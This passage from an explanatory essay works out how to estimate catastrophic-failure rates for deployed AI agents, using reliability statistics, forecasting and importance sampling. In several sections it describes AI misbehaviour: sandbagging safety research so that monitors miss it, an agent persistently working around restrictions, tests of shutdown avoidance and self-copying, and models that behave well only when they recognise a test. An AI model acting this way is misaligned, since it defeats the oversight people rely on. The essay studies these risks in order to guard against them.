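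Counting critical calls may show that there are few enough for a person to check every one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action of an agent that carries out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by risk and reversibility. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that someone who reviews every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The service in the running example makes 22,000 irreversible calls a day but only about two critical ones. For a person to review those two, though, the operator must identify them before they run, which is harder than estimating afterwards how many there were.

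### What Anthropic measured

The 0.8% in the running example comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls. In that study, Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% as having some human involvement. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

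Claude also scored each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). One group of similar calls, for planting hidden code to steal access keys, averaged 6.0. Another, for moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals around a laboratory, averaged 4.8. Even a score of 10 would not show that a call could cause a catastrophe, because "substantial harm" includes far smaller events.

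Each limitation of the study affects the count differently:

- Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data behind Claude's classifications. In validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, though it adds that customers may review an agent's work later, out of its sight.
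- Because Claude saw each call in isolation, it could miss harm that depended on what came next. This makes the count of irreversible actions too low.
- Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades were real. This makes the count too high.

The 80% figure does not measure how well the safeguards work. It is also an average over all calls, and the rate may be different for critical ones. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. If a fifth of the 800 opportunities in the running example had no safeguard, the average m would rise from 0.01 to about 0.21. The service would then have a catastrophe about once every 60 years instead of once every 1,250.

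Anthropic also found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, its programming agent, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which it considers reasonable oversight. That may be true for code that someone can test and revise, but an interruption can easily come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

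A random sample of a million calls is too small to find critical calls reliably. At 800 critical calls per billion, it would contain 0.8 on average and have a 45% chance of containing none. Anthropic's software also leaves out groups of calls that come from only a few customers, and calls that control a power grid might well be one such group.

An operator would do better to sample only irreversible calls. A million of those would contain about 100 critical ones, enough to estimate their share to within about 20%. If the classifier flagged those 100 and one in every 1,000 harmless calls, reviewers would have to find the critical calls among about 1,100 flagged ones. That would take a few days for people with permission to read them.

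### One target in seven units

The running example applies the last two filters together to get from 8 million irreversible calls to 800 critical ones. For instance, the agent might have enough access at 1 in 1,000 of the irreversible calls, which leaves 8,000. If nobody could undo the damage in time for 1 in 10 of those, 800 would remain.

The table divides the target of one catastrophe in 10,000 years by the number of units in a year. It adds three more invented inputs: 1,000 tokens per tool call, 50 tool calls per task and four model versions a year.

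| Unit | Number per year | Tolerable chance of catastrophe per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 trillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Tool call | 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Task | 20 million | 1 in 200 billion |
| Irreversible tool call | 8 million | 1.25 in 100 billion |
| Critical opportunity | 800 | 1.25 in 10 million |
| Model version | 4 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Deployment | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Every row describes the same service with the same risk, so a reliability figure is meaningless without a unit. If the developer advertised a catastrophic failure rate of "one in a billion", that would beat the target by a factor of 125 when measured per critical opportunity, but it would mean one catastrophe a year when measured per tool call.

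*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an online essay, argues that society will depend on AI so heavily that it should demand more reliability from it than any past technology has achieved. The essay doesn't name a unit for measuring reliability, and commenters who tried to quantify the idea used different ones. One suggested the "five nines" (99.999%) common for servers, which usually refers to the share of time they are working and allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Another used nines for an AI system's accuracy, then credited cars with about six nines because they crash roughly once in 100,000 miles and meet several hazards per mile. A third asked what people wanted the nines to measure.

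The essay's argument holds if N grows in proportion to use. If the service's use grew 25-fold, as OpenRouter's did between January and October, N would rise to 20,000 opportunities a year, and the operator would have to reduce a × m to 5 in a billion to stay on target. But N need not grow in proportion to use, because the operator decides which new tasks come with dangerous permissions.

### Pilots and drivers

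The 2022 post *Humans are very reliable agents* shows how much an estimated failure rate can depend on the assumed number of opportunities to fail. It cites around 40 million airline flights a year before the pandemic, with only a handful of fatal crashes. Assuming that each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash the plane, it estimates a failure rate of about one in a billion. For American drivers, it uses one death per 100 million miles and assumes 100 decisions per mile, which gives a rate of one in 10 billion, about five orders of magnitude better than a very good deep-learning model.

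The flights and crashes are real data, but the figure of 100 chances per flight is a guess. For the same number of crashes, assuming one chance per flight would put pilots' failure rate at one in 10 million chances, and assuming 10,000 would put it at one in 100 billion. The comparison with AI depends just as much on how chances are counted, because the model's failure rate is per piece of text and the drivers' rate is per decision. Counting one decision per mile would shrink the drivers' lead from five orders of magnitude to between three and four. The author calls the numbers rough estimates and expects people to remain far ahead on any reasonable count.

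A pilot makes a great many control movements during a flight, but the filters exclude nearly all of them because they are reversible. The pilot usually has time to correct a bad movement at cruising height but may not just before landing, so the critical opportunities for error come mostly near the ground. Several commenters objected along these lines. One wrote that drivers make far more than 100 decisions per mile and can easily correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. Another remembered reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it.

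If that recollection is accurate, a two-hour flight would contain 20 errors, and 40 million such flights would contain 800 million. With four crashes a year, one error in 200 million would end in a crash. Pilots would then be quite error-prone, and flying would be safe because of everything that catches their errors, including the pilots themselves. The post attributes all of this safety to a low value of a, when much of it comes from a low value of m.

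If the same corrections worked for an AI pilot, it might therefore not need a failure rate of one in a billion per decision. But they might not work because, as another commenter pointed out, people have shaped everyday jobs around human mistakes, and an AI system makes different ones.

Deliberate crashes should be counted per flight, without multiplying the number of flights by 100, because a pilot who has decided to crash can do so at almost any moment, and one decision covers the whole flight. Replying to a comment, the author cites a list of eight suicides by pilots on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them doubtful, out of about a billion flights, or about one in 125 million.

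### Harm built from many small steps

The filters miss harm that builds up from many actions that are each harmless alone. Anthropic's sabotage report describes a model that deliberately does safety research slightly badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The model might write buggy code, take too long over experiments or recommend unpromising ideas. Each act is simple, but to cause a catastrophe the model would probably have to do this very often, while keeping its failures no more frequent or severe than people would expect from its work in other fields. Almost every step would be reversible and nobody would call any of them critical, so an operator using the filters would count no opportunities.

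The sensible unit to count is the whole project. Counting every step would also be wrong, since no single step could cause the catastrophe. Suppose the service in the running example also runs 200 long research projects a year, each with 5,000 tool calls (both figures are invented). These million calls are only 0.1% of its traffic, but the projects add 200 opportunities, which raises N to 1,000 and tightens the limit on a × m to 1 in 10 million.

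For such a project, a is the probability that the agent works towards the harm for long enough to bring it about. Multiplying an error rate per call by 5,000 does not give this probability. If the harm takes 100 flawed steps in the same direction, and errors occur independently at 1 in 10,000 calls, a project contains half an error on average and will practically never reach 100. But a single persistent aim could produce all 100. Accidents therefore matter much less here than for single critical actions, and the risk depends almost entirely on whether the flawed steps share a cause.

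Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* found its evidence more reassuring about harm that requires long, reliable execution while evading detection than about harm from one-off actions. A model has more chances to slip up in a long campaign. This argument is less reassuring about sandbagging, because deliberately doing poor work takes little skill. Anthropic's later report rates monitoring as only weak protection against sandbagging, partly because a model might sandbag without visible reasoning that a monitor could catch.

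Sometimes the steps belong to different agents. Stein mentions a possible bank run in which many financial agents withdraw their clients' money at once. Each withdrawal is legitimate and no single operator sees all of them, so neither the tool call nor the project is a suitable unit for counting opportunities. A regulator could instead count the days on which total withdrawals by agents could exceed the bank's available cash. A cap on that total would remove the opportunity. Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

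Few operators could count long projects from their existing records. Anthropic cannot reliably link customers' separate API requests, so its API sample contains no sequences of requests. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where the 99.9th percentile for time worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. An operator who controls the whole service can attach a project number to every tool call and count the projects directly.

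## Estimating the chance of failure at one opportunity

With 800 opportunities a year, the service in the running example meets its target only if a × m is at most 1.25 in 10 million. To check this, the operator can stage opportunities in a test environment, let the agent and its safeguard handle them, and count the catastrophes that would have followed. At such low rates the count will usually be zero, so the operator has to know how strong the evidence from a count of zero is.

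### What a run without failures proves

As with the actions in the opening formula, n independent trials that each fail with probability p all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so after a clean run the operator can rule out every value of p that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The bound is therefore

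p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a × m is at most 1.25 in 10 million, the operator needs 3 ÷ 0.000000125 = 24 million clean trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the operator needs 37 million clean trials.

The 95% means that if p were above the bound, the test would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That probability also depends on what the operator had reason to believe about p before the test.

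A service that meets the target can still easily fail this test. A service exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing 24 million trials without a failure. The chance is 22% at half the limit and 74% at a tenth of it. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 38 million. With the invented inputs, a × m is one in a million, so the operator should expect 24 failures in 24 million trials and would almost certainly learn that the service misses its target.

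Testing the agent and the safeguard separately takes far fewer trials. The operator can measure a by staging ordinary opportunities, and measure m by having testers or a second AI system stage attempts. The table applies the 3/n rule to the five ways of meeting the target worked out earlier.

| Where the burden falls | Trials of the agent | Staged attempts against the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Better safeguard, same agent | 30,000 | 2,400 |
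| Better agent, same safeguard | 240,000 | 300 |
| Equal shares | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| AI control, with an attempt at every opportunity | none | 24 million |
| No safeguard | 24 million | none |

Equal shares need the least testing, about 17,000 trials in all. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so our confidence that both hold is only 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about a quarter more trials. The saving also depends on staged attempts being as hard to stop as real ones.

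### The limits of testing

In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not establish the reliability that society was starting to demand of software. One pair, Butler and Finelli, worked at NASA, where the requirement for flight software was about one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. They calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

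Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for as long again. Measured in trials, the chance of no failures in the next k trials after n trials without failure is about n/(n + k). Ten thousand years of the invented service contain 8 million opportunities, so after 24 million trials without failure, the chance of no failures in that period is about 24/(24 + 8), or 75%.

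They then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. One candidate is the developer's record, but if all n earlier systems met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes. Few developers know that their earlier systems met such a standard. Another candidate is debugging, but in one set of test data, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

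Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs so rarely that a short test can cover a lifetime of them. If flight software received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from more than a million years to 16 months. They set this case aside because flight controls process at least ten inputs a second. The exception fits the running example, which has about two opportunities a day. If a trial takes a minute and 1,000 copies of the agent run at once, 24 million trials take 17 days.

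Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle for the AI service than it was for aircraft. But the operator would still have to invent 24 million distinct, realistic critical situations, and the service encounters only 800 real ones a year. A person or program would also have to judge whether each outcome was catastrophic, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

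Engineers have mostly responded by setting lower reliability requirements for the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear industry guideline that forbids assuming a PFD below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. An AI operator who adopted that limit would still need *a* to be at most 1 in 800. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for its highest integrity level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard's guidance also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

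In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that training can't remove all of a model's harmful outputs because these come from a huge number of defects, each of them rare, much like the faults that show up once in 5,000 years. The external guards they recommend would move most of the burden of proof from *a* to *m*. But they concede that checking an AI system's work will often take more AI, so the guard may also be hard to verify.

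### Adding prior knowledge

An operator usually knows something about the failure rate before testing begins. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When tests produce no failures, though, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and an assessor who chooses that shape for convenience may add assumptions that nobody can defend.

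*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by asking for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Their assessor has confidence θ that the cars already meet a design goal ε, and wants 95% confidence in a looser bound p. In the worst case, all of the confidence θ sits exactly at ε and the rest sits just above p, where a clean record does least to discredit it. For a record with no failures, the number of trials works out at

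n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the death rate for human drivers, about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and ε to a hundredth of that. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident in the goal needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

In the running example, assume the design goal is a hundredth of the limit on a × m. Prior confidence of 90% that the service meets this goal reduces the requirement from 24 million trials to 6 million, while 10% raises it to 42 million. At 50% the requirement stays at 24 million, so the 3/n rule gives nearly the same answer as a worst-case assessor with that prior confidence. At 95% the formula requires no trials, because the assessor has already assumed the conclusion. No test, however long, can support a bound stricter than ε.

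The method's estimate is only as reliable as the grounds for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. An AI operator could similarly be 90% confident in a fixed rule that blocks certain switching commands. It is hard to see what would justify the same confidence that the agent would avoid those commands without the rule.

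More cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor commits only to a few points of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the software must handle about ten times as many, between 39,000 and 47,000 in their examples. They add that even small departures from independence between trials can change such results considerably.

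They also discuss what to do after a failure, which matters for AI because developers usually retrain and retest a model that fails a test. An earlier analysis by Littlewood and Wright found that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than starting a new count after the repair. In the uniform-prior case, one failure raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229. Under some sets of beliefs in the conservative method, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

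### Extrapolating from near-failures

A pass-or-fail test discards information. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near-failures to forecast failures that testers have never seen. Their basic quantity is a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. The forecast has five steps:

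1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line, extend it to the fraction 1/n for a deployment of n queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

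The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this plot.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the straight line continues, it falls by the same factor for each further tenfold increase in queries, to 6.1 at 10,000 (a probability of 1 in 460) and 4.1 at 100,000 (1 in 60). A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answer, but someone who sent the worst of 100,000 queries sixty times would probably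 get one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, one model wrote 100,000 queries, and they used small subsets to forecast the worst query in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst query, including test sets as small as 100, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries forecast too low 72% of the time.

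For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate, and the average error across the settings was a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by several orders of magnitude. Larger test sets helped, but the line is always fitted to only ten points.

Another experiment tested behavior closer to an agent's own misconduct. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst-case probability were much more accurate here, with an average error of about 15%. However, the probabilities were larger and easier to measure, and a model's choice between two written answers may not match what it does with real tools.

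For an agent, an opportunity takes the place of a query, and a is the average elicitation probability over all opportunities. If the invented figures above described staged opportunities for the service, averaging over the extended line would put a at about 1.3 in a million. More than nine-tenths of that comes from situations rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the test set would mostly have missed. This estimate is about a tenth of the maximum allowed with the service's present safeguard, 1 in 80,000. That margin is not comfortable given the accuracy of the forecasts, since an underestimate by a factor of ten would use it up.

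### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Accurately estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of runs, so doing this for 1,000 queries could take as many runs as the direct test of 24 million trials. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This calculation leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

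In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues present a way to count every harmful answer with less computation. They use *importance sampling*, an established technique for rare events, which draws samples from a source where the event is common and then corrects for the higher frequency. Their source is an unsafe version of the model under test. To make it, they measure the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add that difference to its activity while it writes.

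The weight of each answer from the unsafe version is the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. In 500 samples, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000, so the original model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is 50/500 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The original model would have needed about 100,000 samples to produce one harmful answer.

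A version that is too unsafe writes answers that the original would almost never give, which makes the estimate erratic. The researchers therefore blend the two models, or let the unsafe version write only the opening words, and look for the settings that give the steadiest estimates. In tests on five openly available models, their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

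The same experiments show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model would answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

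Harmless-looking changes in wording also had large effects. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways that were not designed to defeat the safety training. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An operator who tested only the original wording would underestimate the probability for that rewording by a factor of about two million. This is a strong reason to spread trials over many versions of a situation, since even a million trials of one version would bound the probability only for that version.

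Importance sampling can also miss a risk altogether if the original model would cause harm in a way that the unsafe version hardly ever tries. The estimate will then usually be too low, with nothing to indicate the error. Angell and colleagues note that their method also needs access to the model's internals and relies on another model's judgments of harm, which can be wrong. They tested it only on single answers from small models that don't reason at length before answering. An agent's sabotage might take hundreds of steps, and each step would multiply the weight by another ratio, so the estimates would probably become much noisier.

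### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without observing a bad output. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an engineering assistant that must never propose anything like a doomsday device. Suppose that a proposal is catastrophic only if it scores very high on 20 measures at once, and that researchers can find the model's internal feature that drives each measure. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, and the features are independent, all 20 are active together on 1 input in 10^40. Researchers could calculate this probability from the model's structure, though it is far too small to measure by sampling.

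To do this for a whole network, the researchers would describe the possible inputs as a probability distribution and calculate how each layer changes it. One version approximates each layer's activity with a many-dimensional bell curve, and uses its averages and correlations to calculate those of the next layer. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the distribution at the final layer.

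In their experiments, these methods had not yet done better than importance sampling. The bell curve is a rough approximation, and it is probably least accurate in the far tail, which is the part that matters here. The calculation with 20 features assumes they activate independently. If one shared cause activates all of them together, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The proposal also assumes a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, which the researchers don't yet know how to build.

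If it worked, the approach would help most with an AI system that pretends to be safe during testing. Such a system might slip up so rarely that no tester would catch it. But a catastrophe needs a complicated sequence of actions, which a system is far more likely to produce deliberately than by accident. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects a deceptive system to have a much higher probability of catastrophe than an honest one, even if both probabilities are minute. A rough estimate would be enough to tell the two systems apart.

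### What a clean deployment record proves

Real use provides more trials than any test. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its own models had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions without raising an alert at the highest severity level.

An absence of alerts is weaker evidence than an absence of attempts, because the monitor may miss some. If it detects a fraction d of attempts, no alerts in n sessions means that a × d is at most about 3/n, so a, the rate of serious attempts per session, is at most about 3/(n × d). For example, after 30 million sessions without an alert, the upper bound on a is 1 in 10 million if the monitor is perfect, 1 in 5 million if it detects half of attempts, and 1 in 100,000 if it detects 1 in 100. If it detects none, the lack of alerts provides no bound on a.

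The operator can't estimate d from the alerts, so it has to plant attempts and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 300 out of 300, the 3/n rule gives a d of at least 99%, but only for attempts like the planted ones. A model that tries to hide an attempt may choose a method that no tester thought of.

Most coding sessions also offer no chance to start a catastrophe. If 1 in 10,000 did (an invented share), 30 million sessions would contain 3,000 opportunities. Even with a perfect monitor, we could then establish an upper bound on a of only 1 in 1,000, which is not low enough for any option in the running example that relies on the agent's own restraint.

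### Whether tests resemble deployment

All these methods except the last assume that the test situations are a fair sample of real ones. Jones and colleagues say they studied only the difference in number between test and real situations, not any other difference. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point earlier about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary greatly from one site to another.

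OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. A record without failures is therefore evidence only about the models that produced it, and a more persistent successor may fail in situations where they stopped.

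Even a large number of trials can miss a serious risk if the tests leave out a small share of real opportunities. Suppose that 1% of real opportunities in the running example are of a kind that the tests leave out. Twenty-four million clean trials provide no evidence about that 1%, so the agent and its safeguard could fail at every one of those opportunities, causing eight catastrophes a year. To rule this out by testing alone, the operator would have to show that the tests omit fewer than 1 in 8 million real opportunities, or about one every 10,000 years of service, which no one can do for situations that nobody has thought of.

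The gap is worse if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The Alignment Research Center lists this as one reason training against staged attacks may fail, since a capable system might avoid catastrophic actions whenever it suspects it is in training. Evaluation awareness affects the 3/n rule in the same way as an imperfect detector. If the agent behaves well in every test it recognises, only the tests it mistakes for real use provide evidence. If those make up 1% of the tests, 24 million trials shrink to 240,000, and the bound loosens from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 80,000. The operator needs that percentage to correct the bound, but it would be very hard to measure if the model concealed when it suspected a test. An agent that waits for one particular moment to cause harm could also pass the tests it mistakes for real use.

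Recognizing a test can also make the estimate of *a* too high. An agent that decides a power-grid emergency is only a simulation might take a risk that it would avoid with a real grid.

The best defence is to build tests from real use. OpenAI replayed internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. It judged the actions they still missed to be of low severity. Replays of real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, but there are few of them for rare events. The running example has only 800 opportunities a year, so a first year without an attempt would put an upper limit of about 1 in 270 on *a*. Reaching the 1 in 2,800 needed under equal shares would take more than ten years without an attempt. At four model versions a year, the operator would have replaced the model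 about forty times by then.

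## How shared causes change the number of independent chances

Even an operator who knew a exactly would not know how likely the service is to make at least one attempt in a given year. The running example's average of 0.08 attempts a year could come from single attempts about twelve years apart, or from a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a flaw that causes 800 attempts in its first year. Both cases have the same catastrophe frequency F, but they need different safeguards, and a clean year is much stronger evidence about the second case than about the first.

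### Why copies of one model fail together

Running copies of an agent share their weights and the training that produced them, the operator's standing instructions, the software that connects them to their tools and often the documents they consult. If the instructions wrongly describe a live power grid as a simulator, every copy reads that error. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a voting scheme for AI validators, treats validators that share a model family, prompt template or document collection as likely to fail together unless measurements suggest otherwise. Models from different companies also pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

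Failures of ordinary software often cluster too, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. Inputs that trigger a fault tend to follow one another, so a sudden change in driving conditions can lead a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Operating conditions can also get harsher, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks could corrupt its own state by writing down a false assumption and relying on it for weeks.

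*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, gives the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for n groups of AI systems and calls it naive. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries and warns that this assumes independence. The multiplication doesn't require independence, just as it doesn't for F. Independence matters when converting the expected number of failures into the chance of having any.

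### Chance and ignorance

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the next toss is *aleatory*, meaning that no amount of study will remove it, even for a fair coin. We may also be unsure whether the coin is biased, and we can reduce this *epistemic* uncertainty by tossing it many times.

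A language model picks its outputs partly at random, so its behaviour at one opportunity is partly like a coin toss. Some opportunities will also confuse the model more than others, but this variation averages out if they arrive independently. The model's average disposition, a, is like the coin's bias. It is the same for all 800 opportunities, and nobody knows it exactly. An attempt today would be a reason to expect more attempts, but only because we don't know a exactly.

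Suppose that attempts are independent once a is fixed. The chance of N opportunities without an attempt is then (1 − a)^N. Since the operator doesn't know a, it has to average this over the values that a might take, weighting each by its probability. With E standing for that average,

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − E[(1 − a)^N]

This is a *mixture model*. For a given average a, the chance it gives of at least one attempt never exceeds the chance when attempts are independent. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0 or 2 in 10,000, which averages 1 in 10,000. At 0 the AI never makes an attempt, and at 2 in 10,000 it has a 14.8% chance of making at least one in a year. The average is 7.4%, compared with 7.7% when a is exactly 1 in 10,000. When a doubles, the expected number of attempts also doubles, but the chance of at least one less than doubles, because some of the extra attempts fall in years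 that already have one. The chance of no attempts, (1 − a)^N, is a convex function of a, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average a (Jensen's inequality).

The result can't fall below the average a either, since 800 opportunities are at least as risky as one. Unless one attempt makes others less likely, the result in the running example therefore lies between 0.01% and 7.7%. If one does, the result could reach 8% at most.

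A mixture distribution makes failures cluster only if a single random draw applies to many opportunities. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, models a warehouse robot by adding a small probability of extreme failure to the usual spread of picking times. His simulation makes a new draw for each run, so an extreme failure in one run is no evidence about the next. An AI model's disposition is drawn once, in training, and every copy shares it.

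### Three cases with the same average

The following cases all have 800 opportunities a year and an average a of 1 in 10,000. Their inputs are invented.

- **Independent attempts:** the operator knows that a is exactly 1 in 10,000.
- **Shared flaw:** there is a 1% chance that training left a flaw that makes a equal to 1 in 100. Without the flaw, a is zero.
- **All or nothing:** there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model makes an attempt at every opportunity. Otherwise it never makes one.

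In the shared-flaw case, a flawed model has a 1 − 0.99^800 = 99.97% chance of making at least one attempt in a year. Multiplying by the 1% chance of the flaw gives 1.0%. The *effective number of chances* is the number of independent opportunities, each at the average a, that would give the same probability:

effective number = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − average a)

With P at 1.0%, this comes to about 100.

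| Case | Chance of any attempt in a year | Effective number of chances | Average attempts in a year that has any | Chance of any catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 7.7% | 800 | 1.04 | 0.080% |
| Shared flaw | 1.0% | about 100 | 8 | 0.077% |
| All or nothing | 0.01% | 1 | 800 | 0.010% |

The last column assumes that the safeguard misses 1 attempt in 100 at random and that nobody intervenes after an attempt. The shared flaw makes an attempt far less likely than in the independent case, but it barely changes the chance of a catastrophe, because when attempts happen there are about eight of them, and each is a separate chance for the safeguard to miss. The chance of a catastrophe falls substantially only in the all-or-nothing case, where a bad year would have roughly eight catastrophes.

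F is 0.0008 in all three cases, eight times the target. An operator could bring the all-or-nothing service within the target without making it safer, by restating the target as the probability of at least one catastrophe. That is reasonable for a harm that can happen only once, such as the loss of something irreplaceable, but for a harm that can happen again, such as a regional blackout, it leaves seven of the eight catastrophes uncounted.

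The effective number of chances depends on what the operator knows as well as on the service. If engineers inspected the model in the shared-flaw case and found the flaw, they would know that a was 1 in 100. The attempts would then count as independent again, giving 800 effective chances and an expected eight attempts each year.

### Attempts that arrive together

Some harms need several attempts. As another invented condition, suppose an agent can cause a blackout only by disabling ten backup systems in the same year, with one attempt for each. If attempts are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is about 3 in a billion billion. With the shared flaw it is 0.28%, because a flawed model averages eight attempts a year and makes at least ten in 28% of years. In the all-or-nothing case it is 0.01%. The independent case is by far the safest of the three for this kind of harm, even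 though it has the highest chance of at least one attempt.

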